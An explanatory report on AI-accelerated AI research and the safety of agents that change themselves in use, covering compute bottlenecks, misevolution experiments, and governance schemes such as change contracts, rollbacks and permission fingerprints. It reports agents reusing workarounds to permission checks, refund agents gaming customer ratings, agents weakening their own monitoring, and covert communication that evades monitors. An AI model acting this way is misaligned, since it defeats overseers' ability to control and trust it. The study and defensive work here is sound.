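The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. Claude now reviews every proposed change as well. Anthropic found that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Relying on it alone would therefore mean accepting code on weaker evidence, and the alternative is to keep people checking for the bugs it misses.

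Choosing what to work on could be the next constraint. Anthropic acknowledges in its essay that people still decide which problems matter, but argues that most AI progress is incremental and comes from scaling a system up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. Claude is good at that. Anthropic also argues that gains would compound even if Claude never learned good judgment. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if people must still choose the direction and that takes them a fixed amount of time, Amdahl's law limits the total speedup, however fast the rest becomes. Gains can keep compounding only if the time people spend on those choices keeps shrinking.

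### Whether research labour can replace compute

The most disputed bottleneck is compute for experiments. AI can supply more research labour, but ideas about training have to be tried out, and each trial uses chips. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If labour and compute matter equally, research effort *E* is

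*E* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where *L* is research labour, *C* is compute, and ρ is just a convenient way of writing σ in the formula. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *C*. The table shows what happens to research effort if labour grows tenfold and compute stays the same:

| σ | Research effort | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.0 times | 1 |
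| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 times | None |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | None |

The parameter σ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If it is below 1, adding labour without more compute soon stops helping, and an explosion driven by software alone would stall. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimate was about 2.6 in the baseline model, which implies fairly easy substitution, but near zero in their other model, which implies almost none.

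The difference comes from what counts as an experiment. The baseline uses total research compute. The alternative assumes useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest current models. Since those models keep growing, a company can have far more chips than before and still run few such experiments. Both assumptions are partly true. Researchers test many ideas on small models, but some ideas work or fail only at full scale. Data from four companies over a decade isn't enough to choose between the two assumptions.

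Newer estimates mostly start from the observed acceleration and work backwards to the increase in labour it would require. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, separates progress due to better methods from progress due to larger training runs. If each contributes one unit a year, and compute keeps contributing one, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total from two units to four. If methods originally contributed two thirds of the total, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three. She assumes that σ is 1 and that labour and compute matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, her rough final figure is ten times.

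Anthropic staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelve times, which Cotra finds a surprisingly good match for her calculation. This is weak support, given how unreliable such self-reports have been. Her calculation also isn't evidence that compute is not a bottleneck, because it assumes the value of σ. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could make methods improve three times as fast.

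Davidson concludes only that, if AI labour really has doubled the pace of progress without a matching increase in compute, the strongest bottleneck views, with σ near zero, must be wrong. Compute could still become a constraint later, as labour grows further ahead of it. Some better methods may also appear only when training runs get larger, in which case software progress would slow whenever growth in the supply of chips did. METR reports no foreseeable bottleneck of this kind, but it can't publish its evidence. Whitfill has since worked with Tom Cunningham on a model of how AI may speed up AI research. According to METR's July 2026 summary of the model, whether the acceleration becomes self-sustaining depends on how strong the feedback effects are.

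For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and at universities including Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers largely agreed that agents would develop from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in companies.

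Company researchers can see unreleased models, which gives them better evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before the year in which METR found that progress had doubled, so some of the sceptics may have changed their minds. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and AI research for internal use. If they are right, public models will become a worse guide to how fast the work is going.

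## How self-made changes go wrong after deployment

A company can test a successor model before it replaces the old one, but it can't do the same for an agent that changes itself while people are using it. An agent that passed its tests in March may have edited its memory, skills and tools hundreds of times by June, and it is the June version that has access to customers' accounts. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, improvement during use is also the most widely deployed kind of self-improvement.

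Mistakes last longer in an agent that changes itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. The first uses the workaround once and keeps no record of it. The second saves it as a skill, earns a high score for finishing the task, and uses the skill again in later jobs. A model trained on records of those jobs may then learn the same workaround.

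### What can go wrong over many updates

Gong and colleagues call their subject *evolutionary safety*: whether a system stays safe as it builds on its own earlier changes. They describe six forms of damage, which can overlap:

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent drift | Updates shift an agent's priorities away from its goals | A research agent comes to prefer publishable findings to replicated ones |
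| Error accumulation | Later updates build on an earlier mistake | An inaccurate summary becomes the basis for new skills |
| Experience contamination | False, biased or hostile material enters what the agent keeps | An agent saves a strategy without the conditions that made it safe |
| Safety-property erosion | A constraint weakens while performance improves | A model gets better at its task but refuses fewer harmful requests |
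| Evaluator drift and selection distortion | The judge changes, or a fixed judge has a blind spot | A judge that scores only finished tasks favours agents that ignore permissions |
| Inheritance and propagation | A fault reaches successors or other agents | A model passes on a trait through training data that never mentions it |

They also sort the damage by whether it is in the agent's stored files, the model's weights, the evaluators and other feedback, the hardware and low-level software that enforce limits, or the procedure that produces updates. Faults in that procedure can have the widest effects. An unsafe repair skill affects only the jobs that use it, whereas a new rule that admits skills without a security check affects every skill the agent saves afterwards.

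The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as evidence. Some of the studies behind it examined a single episode of training, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that such results don't by themselves show that a system drifts over successive updates.

### Testing a sequence of versions

A normal safety test scores one version of a system. Gong and colleagues propose testing a single version, the change from one version to the next, the whole series of versions, and the lineage, which for them also includes any skills, data and models that other systems derived from it. For one update, the change in risk is

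Δ*r* = *r*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *J*, *E*) − *r*(*S*ₜ; *J*, *E*)

- *r* is the measured rate of one kind of harm, such as privacy leaks.
- *S*ₜ is the system before the update, and *S*ₜ₊₁ is the system after it.
- *J* is the judge and *E* is the test environment. Both must stay the same, because otherwise a higher rate might only reflect a stricter judge.

A company could check every update this way and still miss a slow decline in safety. Suppose it accepts any update that raises the rate of harmful actions by no more than half a percentage point. Forty such updates could raise the rate by 20 points, even though each one passed the check. Comparing the newest version with the original would reveal the rise.

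A tester can check whether an agent's updates caused a problem by running two copies of the agent on the same tasks and stopping one from saving anything. To check whether a bad influence has become permanent, the tester can expose the agent to it, let the agent keep learning, remove the source, and test again with the agent's stored files intact.

The rule for accepting changes needs a separate test. If an agent proposes two changes, one with a 10% rate of harmful actions and the other with 30%, choosing between them at random gives an average rate of 20%. A rule that always picks the more harmful change, perhaps because that change helps the agent finish more tasks, gives a rate of 30%, which is 10 percentage points higher than random choice. Evaluators can calculate this difference only if the system keeps its rejected proposals.

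Gong and colleagues don't apply these tests to a system themselves, but several experiments have used similar designs.

### The misevolution experiments

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that causes unintended harm. They tested changes to a system's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps an agent follows). For most of these, they let an existing system improve at ordinary tasks and compared its safety scores before and after.

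To study changes to weights, they tested models trained with Absolute Zero, the self-play method described earlier, and with two systems that train agents on self-generated tasks. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, but safety scores fell for every model trained on data it had generated. The decline was gradual in two 200-step Absolute Zero runs. One computer-use agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before self-training, but did neither afterwards. Some of the Absolute Zero models started as base models, which have had little training in refusing requests, so their results are weak evidence about how well refusal training survives self-training.

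For memory, a coding agent called SE-Agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and saved strategies from its attempts. For workflow, a search method called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the way an agent solved programming exercises. Both systems then received requests for harmful code. The table also shows what happened when Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
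|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B base model) | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory result is the most striking because the model's weights stayed the same and its saved strategies came from ordinary bug fixes. Successful attacks rose much less than refusals fell, because in about a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor caused harm.

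The workflow looked harmless to a reader. It generated three solutions and combined them, but the combining step tended to favor the most detailed one, which could also be the most dangerous if the request was harmful. The system was already unsafe at the start, when it refused barely a third of the requests.

The remedies were extra safety training for the model, a line telling the agent to treat memories as references rather than rules, and a safety instruction for the combining step. All helped, but none restored the original level.

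Shao and colleagues tested the tools agents write for themselves, using 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and prompted the agent to write a tool. In the second, careless use of that tool could cause a security problem. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The tool was insecure in 34.5% of all cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks, so scanning new tools for flaws would have missed nearly half of the failures. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

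The tool figures have no baseline, so they show how often the agents' tools led to unsafe results but not how much reusing those tools adds to the ordinary risk of AI-written code.

### Drift without an attacker

An agent can become less safe even if nobody tries to corrupt it and all its experience comes from harmless work. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models and two of the memory methods covered earlier, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank. The agents first collected lessons from harmless web or household tasks, then received harmful tasks.

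Lessons also make the model's input longer, which can change its behaviour regardless of what they contain. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that agents carried out, using ReasoningBank:

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
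| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore accounts for most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent learns from successful work how to continue, but not when to stop. Agents became less safe as they retrieved more lessons for each task, and no model returned to its starting level of safety.

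Part of the decline in safety comes from agents becoming more competent. Zhao and colleagues inspected cases in which an agent had changed from safe to unsafe behaviour. In the household tests, between 18% and 39% of these changes, depending on the model, came mainly from lessons that fixed the format of the agent's output. Before those lessons, the agents had failed to do the harmful task because they couldn't format their commands properly, not because they refused.

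*Practice Makes Unsafe* provides some counter-evidence. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents new, harmless tasks after a period of learning. Agents that had learned partly from malicious tasks caused harm in 13.1% of the new tasks, on average. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones in the learning period, the figure fell to 1.5%.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent would obey a harmful request, while Mao and colleagues tested whether it would cause harm when given an innocent one. Harmless experience seems to make agents more likely to obey harmful requests without making them likely to cause harm unprompted. An exception is when the feedback rewards the wrong action.

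### A refund agent that learns from its ratings

Suppose a customer-service agent handles 100 complaints a week and saves each conversation with the customer's rating. Company policy entitles 30 of these customers to a $40 refund. Those 30 get the refund and give five stars, while the other 70 get an explanation and give two stars. The average rating is 2.9, and refunds cost $1,200 a week.

A customer without a valid claim argues until the agent grants a refund, then leaves five stars. The agent saves the conversation. When a similar complaint arrives, it looks up three past cases and finds two refusals with two stars each and one refund with five. It grants the refund, earns another five stars, and saves that conversation too. The next search may return two refunds and one refusal, and the one after that only refunds. Eventually the agent refunds everyone, with an average rating of 5.0 and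 refunds costing $4,000 a week.

Every record in the agent's memory is true, and each decision follows from the records it found. But the agent's ratings keep rising after they stop tracking quality, as scores do when a reward model favours long answers, so a manager who watched only the ratings would think the agent was having its best month so far.

Shao and colleagues observed a similar change in a simulation. They ran the agent through 100 rounds with simulated customers and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs recorded that, between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. With only ten queries per test, one changed answer moves the result by ten percentage points, so the simulation can't establish how sudden such changes usually are. But it suggests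 that a monthly check could easily miss when the behaviour changes.

A test before release would not have caught the problem either. In a related experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote misleading histories for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In one case, an agent whose past reassurances had earned good feedback told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The seven models never acted against the interests of the user or the business without memory, but with these histories they did so in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling the agents to treat their memories only as references reduced the average to 51.4%. The 71.8% figure partly reflects how the cases were written, so it doesn't predict how often real agents will fail.

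*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) calls this pattern *compositional drift*, meaning that reasonable updates add up to behaviour nobody authorised. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, about two thirds of a shift towards hasty decisions remained after Tallam restored the agent's original instructions but left its memory in place.

### Hostile content that becomes a lasting skill

A malicious request normally ends with the conversation, but if the agent saves what it did as a skill, it can repeat the harm for a later user who makes an innocent request. Mao and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that sets up an automation that sends private settings files to an outside address, then saves it as the team's standard setup. Much later, someone asks the agent to apply the standard setup to a new project, and the agent exposes that person's files too.

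To measure how often this happens, Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. The first 18 tasks alternated between groups of three malicious tasks and groups of three harmless ones, and the agent could update its skills after each group. Before every task, the researchers erased everything except the skill library. The last three tasks were harmless and ran in a new session, so any harm there that a fresh agent wouldn't have caused had to come from the library.

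The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. One method wrote very general unsafe skills that its agent never retrieved, so they did no harm in the new session. All four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so the results don't show how much a stronger model would help.

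In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent also completed more of the new session's harmless work than without saved skills. An acceptance rule based only on completed work would have favoured those libraries.

In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, three malicious tasks were enough to raise harm in the new session from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. The 16.0% rate with no malicious tasks is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% from their harmless-only control, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Adding harmless tasks to the same update did not dilute the unsafe skill.

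Checking skills both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them reduced harm from 21.3% to 4.0% in one group of tests, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed in the new session from 53.3% to 40.7%. With SecureClaw, an existing tool that applies fixed security rules, harm was 4.7% and the agent completed 60.0% of the harmless tasks.

Agents can also take in hostile material directly. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When instructed to assess the project's safety first, it refused 69.0% of the time. Much of the original failure therefore came from not checking for safety, but even when told to check, the model failed to refuse nearly a third of the time.

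### Spread through a shared library

Sharing a skill library multiplies the effect of one bad skill. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 5% chance per day of getting a job that needs a particular skill. If one agent saves an unsafe version of that skill in its private library, it will use it about once every 20 days. If all the agents share the library and trust its contents, about 50 of them will use the unsafe version on the first day.

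Spread between agents is the least tested of the three causes. Mao and colleagues gave each agent its own library, but their new session carried over only the saved skill files, which is also what a second agent would receive from a shared library. Their results therefore make spread plausible but not certain. A second agent may never open the skill or may not follow it, and the same skill-writing method led to harm in 14.7% of new-session tasks with one agent and 29.3% with another.

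Gong and colleagues collect evidence of other routes. In work on "subliminal learning", one model passed traits to another through generated data that didn't openly express them. In another study, agents with fixed weights learned through repeated feedback to communicate covertly, and leaked confidential information despite explicit restrictions and monitoring of their messages. Both results suggest that reading the shared material may not reveal the problem, although neither involves a skill library.

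Finding the same fault in several agents doesn't prove that it spread between them. The agents may run on the same model or have learned from the same bad data. Gong and colleagues recommend recording where each skill came from, then removing the suspected source from some agents and comparing them with the rest. The collections that Li and colleagues counted already hold about two million skills, so few operators are likely to have such records for everything their agents load.

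### Evidence from real use

The experiments above all took place in laboratories, mostly with tasks designed to expose a weakness. Reports from real use are fewer and harder to interpret. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding tasks had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026; Reuters, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

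The closest real counterpart to the refund simulation is a case identified by IBM. As the website Future Humanism retells it, a customer persuaded a service agent to approve a refund against company policy and then left a positive public review. The agent began granting more such refunds to get more good reviews. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* credits the story to Barbara Booth of CNBC, and Beam AI's *Silent Failure at Scale* dates her article to 1 March 2026.

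The sequence is almost identical to the one Shao and colleagues published six months earlier, but these accounts are second-hand. Future Humanism describes the agent as "optimizing for positive reviews", which could mean that it learned from its own records, or only that its developers had made reviews its goal. Booth's article also covered a drinks manufacturer whose AI system made a costly mistake, producing too many cans because it didn't recognise the holiday labels on them. A system that never changed itself could have made the same mistake.

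## Tracking, approving and undoing changes in a deployed agent

A company that runs a self-changing agent can treat each change as a software release, with limits, a test, an approval and a way to undo it. Most of the tools for this already exist in ordinary software development. They work less well on an agent because some of what it changes is hard to read, and because it builds on earlier changes before anyone has reviewed them.

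### One change, from proposal to release

Suppose a retailer's customer-service agent handles 4,000 complaints a week. Its instructions require a photograph of a damaged parcel before it offers a refund. Customers dislike the wait, so the agent proposes offering the refund first and asking for the photograph afterwards.

*Governed Evolution of Agent Runtimes through Executable Operational Cognition* (Garralda-Barrio, 2026) proposes that every change carry a "change contract" that names the part being changed, the failure the change should fix, the expected improvement, what must stay the same, a test that could prove the change wrong, and the conditions for undoing it. Here the contract might state that decisions will get faster with no rise in refunds to people who aren't entitled to them. Writing the prediction before the change keeps the agent from choosing whichever measure happened to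 improve.

| Step | What the company does | Record it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Checks that the edit touches only files the agent may change | The old and new text, the contract, and the version that proposed the edit, even if the proposal fails |
| Isolated test | Runs a copy with no access to real payments on 500 old complaints | The exact version and tests, with every result |
| Approval | Asks the refunds manager to read the edit and the results | Who approved it, what evidence they saw, and which version they approved |
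| Gradual release | Gives the new version a tenth of the complaints | Which version handled each complaint |
| Observation | Compares refunds, ratings and appeals between the two versions | The measurements, and the limits that trigger a rollback |
| Rollback | Restores the old line if the results cross a limit | The reason, what the company restored, and what it left in place |

The limits are useful only if the agent can't edit them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) keeps the approval records, the budgets and the program that makes payments where the agent can't change them. Lenat ended up with a similar arrangement for EURISKO after its rules had reached the code meant to restrain them.

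The isolated test and the gradual release catch different problems. In the 500 old complaints, the customers had already sent their photographs, so the new version may decide almost all of them correctly. After release, customers can react to the new rule by taking the refund and never sending a photograph, which a replay of old cases can't show, however many it includes.

Before a change can be approved, Zhu and Wang require evidence from someone the proposing agent doesn't control. A clone of the agent or the same agent under another name doesn't count. Their prototype checks this against a fixed list of who controls whom, but it doesn't verify the caller's identity or judge the quality of the evidence. A reviewing agent from another team would therefore qualify even if it ran on the same model and made the same mistakes.

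Human reviewers have a different weakness: they stop paying attention. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem and ask how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting it to get risky actions approved. Workload alone can cause rubber stamping. If an agent proposes 50 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, one person would need more than eight hours a day to review them all.

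Garralda-Barrio's scheme also gives each change a status, from experimental through validated, trusted and canonical to deprecated, which indicates how far other parts of the system should rely on it. The scheme is a design that has not been tested in experiments. Zhu and Wang describe a tested system, RegenHarness, with several of the same steps. It runs fixed regression tests on changes to a robot's harness, requires approval before release, keeps numbered versions, and can roll changes back. Its developers ran it on a real four-legged robot.

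### What people can read and compare

The refund edit is one line of text, so the manager can see exactly what changed. Tallam argues that the parts of an agent with the deepest effects are usually the hardest to inspect, and offers a formula for how difficult each part is to oversee:

*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + 0.05)

- *g* is the difficulty of overseeing the layer.
- *μ* is how often the layer changes.
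- *c* is how strongly it affects later behaviour.
- *r* is how easily people can reverse a change.
- *o* is how easily people can observe a change.

The four inputs run from 0 to 1, and the 0.05 prevents division by a number close to zero. The table uses Tallam's own values:

| Layer | How people can check it | *μ* | *c* | *r* | *o* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Compare the text line by line | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
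| Memory | Read the notes and see what the agent chose to store | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights that change during use | Test the behaviour and keep saved copies | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Tallam chose these values for illustration, so the ranking is argued rather than measured. The ranking also depends on the agent. If the weights never change during use, *μ* is zero for that layer and memory becomes the hardest of the three to oversee.

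Memory scores badly even though anyone can open it, because a reviewer can read all 400 notes in a file without knowing which three the agent will look up for the next complaint or how much weight it will give them. Tallam has no separate layer for skills and code. People can compare versions of these as text, as they can with instructions, but a readable change can still have unexpected effects. In the misevolution experiments, a harmless-looking workflow made an agent much more likely to carry out harmful requests.

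Tallam recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes. For an agent that writes notes every hour, a monthly check of the instruction file is too infrequent and examines the wrong layer.

### Restricting edits to readable rules

A company can also make review easier by limiting the form that changes take. *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that trades shares. Each day, a model reads the news about 16 companies and predicts their returns. An ordinary program then buys the five most promising shares and bets against the five least promising. The model must follow a short list of IF/THEN rules, one of which cuts optimistic predictions by 30% when the VIX, an index of expected swings in the stock market, is above 25.

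The agent improves the list over five rounds. In each round, one component studies the 20 worst trading days and works out which rules contributed to the losses. Another proposes edits to individual rules, such as a new threshold. The system then tries the edited list on a separate month of data and keeps it if the return is close to or above the best so far. Afterwards the rules stay fixed for a two-month test.

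One of the original rules discounted news if the share price had already moved more than 3% in the same direction over five days. The system reversed this rule for AI companies, so a recent rise counted in a share's favour. A reviewer can see that the new rule suits a rising market, ask what will happen when the market falls, and remove the rule without changing the others.

To measure the effect of the restriction, Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared four versions of the agent on AI companies, all using GPT-4o mini:

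| How the agent changed its rules | Return |
|---|---|
| Edits to individual rules | +33.2% |
| Free rewriting of the whole text | −12.1% |
| Edits to individual rules, without studying the worst days | +7.1% |
| No changes | +7.3% |

The free-rewriting version started from the same rules and had the same analysis of bad days and the same validation month. Keeping the rules readable therefore did not hurt performance in this test, and the restriction seems to have helped. Share returns are noisy, so an agent that can rewrite everything after a bad week may discard good rules along with bad ones, and the validation month did not prevent this.

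The restriction may reduce returns in some sectors. On biotech shares, FinCon, an earlier trading agent that revises its beliefs in free text, returned 18.8% with the same model, compared with 12.7% for SHARP. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that free text suits a sector driven by individual events, such as drug approvals. But FinCon differs from SHARP in other ways too, so the six-point gap isn't a clean measure of how much readable rules reduce returns. Across all three sectors tested, SHARP averaged 20.9% and FinCon 15.9%.

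All of these figures come from 122 days of simulated trading, which is too short a period to separate skill from luck with any confidence. The audit trail also relies on the model's own output to show which rules it applied to each trade, and no program checks this. A reviewer can therefore rely on the history of rule changes, but less on the explanation for a particular trade. No person approved the edits in the experiment, although Chen, Zhu and colleagues expect human review in a live system.

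### Why restoring the instructions may not be enough

Suppose the new refund rule goes live on Monday, and the agent writes a note after each of the 400 complaints it handles under it. By Friday, too many customers have kept the money without sending a photograph, so the company restores last week's instruction file. The agent's notes remain, though, and some of them record that customers with damaged parcels got an immediate refund and left five-star ratings. The agent may follow those notes the next time it looks up a similar case.

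Tallam calls this the *ratchet problem*. The small test described earlier, in which about two thirds of a shift towards hasty decisions outlasted a rollback, is an example of it. The edited instructions favoured quick, decisive answers, and the agent stored notes from exchanges in which users preferred speed. A second model then scored how decisive its answers were on five risky tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment:

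| Instructions | Notes | Decisiveness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Kept | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The notes clearly mattered, but the temporary edit may not have been to blame. An agent that had kept its original instructions might have stored similar notes from the same users, and Tallam did not test such an agent for comparison.

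A later pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 measured how much the agent's answers differed in meaning from those of the unedited agent. After the rollback, the difference was still nearly 80% as large as before it. But Tallam had written the pilot's 50 notes in advance, on unrelated technical questions, so they couldn't have preserved anything from the edit. Adding almost any text to a model's input can change its answers, and Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate this effect from lasting drift.

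Tallam also points out that these models keep nothing between calls and work only from what the harness sends them. If the company restores the instructions and deletes the notes, the model receives the same input as before the edit. A full rollback is therefore possible for an agent with fixed weights if someone saved the old state. But it also erases everything useful that the agent learned during the week, such as a warning about a faulty batch of mugs.

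### Using lineage to find what else to check

To keep the useful notes, the company needs to know where each one came from and what the agent later built on it. Garralda-Barrio proposes storing these connections as labelled links, such as "generated by", "depends on", "validated by" and "supersedes". Suppose the faulty edit created version 13 of the agent, while version 12 went on handling the other complaints with access to the same memory and skills. Following the links forward from version 13 might lead to:

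1. the 400 notes it wrote
2. three skills it built from those notes
3. 25 notes that version 12 wrote after loading one of the skills
4. eight new test cases that an engineer copied from version 13's decisions.

A search for everything version 13 wrote would find the notes and skills but miss the last two items. The test cases may be the most harmful, because they would mark the faulty refund decisions as correct and penalize the next version for refusing those refunds. Giving the trial version its own memory and skill library would have kept version 12 off the list.

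The links only identify what to check, so the company can set all of these items aside, test them, and put back the ones that do no harm. This works only if the harness recorded what the agent had read each time it wrote something. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the original source may leave behind effects already built into later changes. They describe one experimental remedy, MemTX, which stores new information separately from what the agent treats as true and records the source of that information.

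Weights are harder to repair. If the company has already fine-tuned a model on that week's conversations, removing the influence of 60 bad notes means returning to a saved model or training again without them. Rolling back also doesn't recover refunds that the agent has already paid.

### Permission for one version, used by another

Suppose the retailer tested its agent in January and, based on those tests, allowed it to issue refunds of up to $40 each and $20,000 a week. By June the agent has different instructions, skills and memories, but the payment system still accepts the same access key. Tallam therefore recommends separating "authorization to act from authorization to become", so that permission to issue refunds does not include permission to change how the agent decides on them.

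One way to enforce this is to tie the permission to a fingerprint of the agent. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) uses a *hash*, a short code computed from data, which in practice changes whenever the data does. The hash covers the identity, version, contents and permissions of every skill and tool. The agent has access only while

*H*(current agent) = *H*(certified agent)

so adding or editing a single tool ends its access. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, which means a supplier could change the program behind it without changing the fingerprint.

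Memories don't affect the hash either. This is deliberate, since otherwise the agent would lose access every time it remembered something. But the agent described earlier that learned from customer ratings to refund everyone changed only its memory, so its fingerprint would have stayed the same throughout. Zhu and Wang's fingerprint has the same gap. Its eight entries include the code, the skills, the choice of model and the policy for managing memory, but not the memories themselves.

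Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, starts from the user's permission instead. When users grant permission, they also set a *transition envelope*, which defines the changes to the agent under which the permission stays valid, and a ceiling on what the agent can do. Below the ceiling, the agent's authority can shrink at any time but can grow only when specified evidence supports it. Evidence from the agent itself can never raise the ceiling. For the retailer, the permission might stay valid after the agent's greeting is reworded, but not after the agent gains a new payment tool.

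A ceiling works even if nobody understands the change. If bad memories lead the agent to refund everyone, it can still waste $20,000 a week, but no more. Zhang proves that changes can't take the agent past the ceiling if every protected action goes through a monitor that the agent can't tamper with and that correctly recognises what each action does. Correct recognition is the harder condition to meet for actions such as sending an email, because the effects depend on what the email says.

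Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit like METR, certify how independently an agent may work. Their five-level scale runs from the user directing the work to the user only being able to watch the agent and switch it off. A certificate applies to a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and working environment. If any of these changes, the developer has to renew the certificate, with a faster procedure for minor updates.

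This would suit agents that developers update every few months. An agent that edits its own prompts daily would need a new certificate every day, even under the faster procedure. Certifying a range of permitted changes, as in Zhang's envelope, would avoid that, but the certifier would then have to test how the agent changes itself as well as how it currently behaves.

### Copies, replacements and restored versions

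Checking each version separately isn't enough when an agent can copy itself. In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent that may spend 100 units creates two modified copies. Each copy passes the check because it stays within the original limit, but together they can spend 200. Copies can also combine their permissions, for instance if one can read private data and the other can send messages outside the company.

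Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, two copies of an agent split whatever permission the original had left. When a new version replaces an old one, the system switches the old one off and the new one on in a single step, so a crash can't leave both active. If the company withdraws a version's permission, all its descendants lose theirs the next time they try to act.

A restored version counts as new, even if its code is identical to an old version's. It needs fresh approval, and it doesn't regain any budget already spent. Otherwise, an agent could spend its budget, restore a copy saved before the spending, and spend the same budget again. In one test of the prototype, an agent used 90 of its 100 tokens before a new version replaced it, and the new version could use only the remaining 10.

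Zhu and Wang used 32 cases to compare their protocol with simplified versions of other rules. The correct decision was to allow the change or action in 14 cases and refuse it in 18.

| Rule | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Permission lasts as long as the session | 14 |
| Any change ends the permission | 18 |
| Withdrawing a permission cancels those passed on from it | 23 |
| Each new version must stay within fixed limits | 29 |
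| Zhu and Wang's full protocol | 32 |

The perfect score is weak evidence, because Zhu and Wang wrote the cases and built the protocol to handle them. The other rows are more informative. The session rule allowed everything and the strict rule refused everything, so neither is much use for an agent that changes often. Fixed limits failed in only three cases, all involving copies or permissions inherited from earlier versions. A company that runs a single copy of its agent might therefore get most of the protection from a much simpler system.

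Zhu and Wang also connected the prototype to the Darwin Gödel Machine's code. They used its editing tool to make one scripted change, restarted the edited agent, and confirmed that the system accepted the new version and refused the old one. They did not run the machine's search, so they haven't yet tested the protocol on an agent that chooses its own changes.

### How many deployed agents keep such records

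There is little evidence about real deployments. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They found few documented deployments in which people can reliably trace every important action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards.

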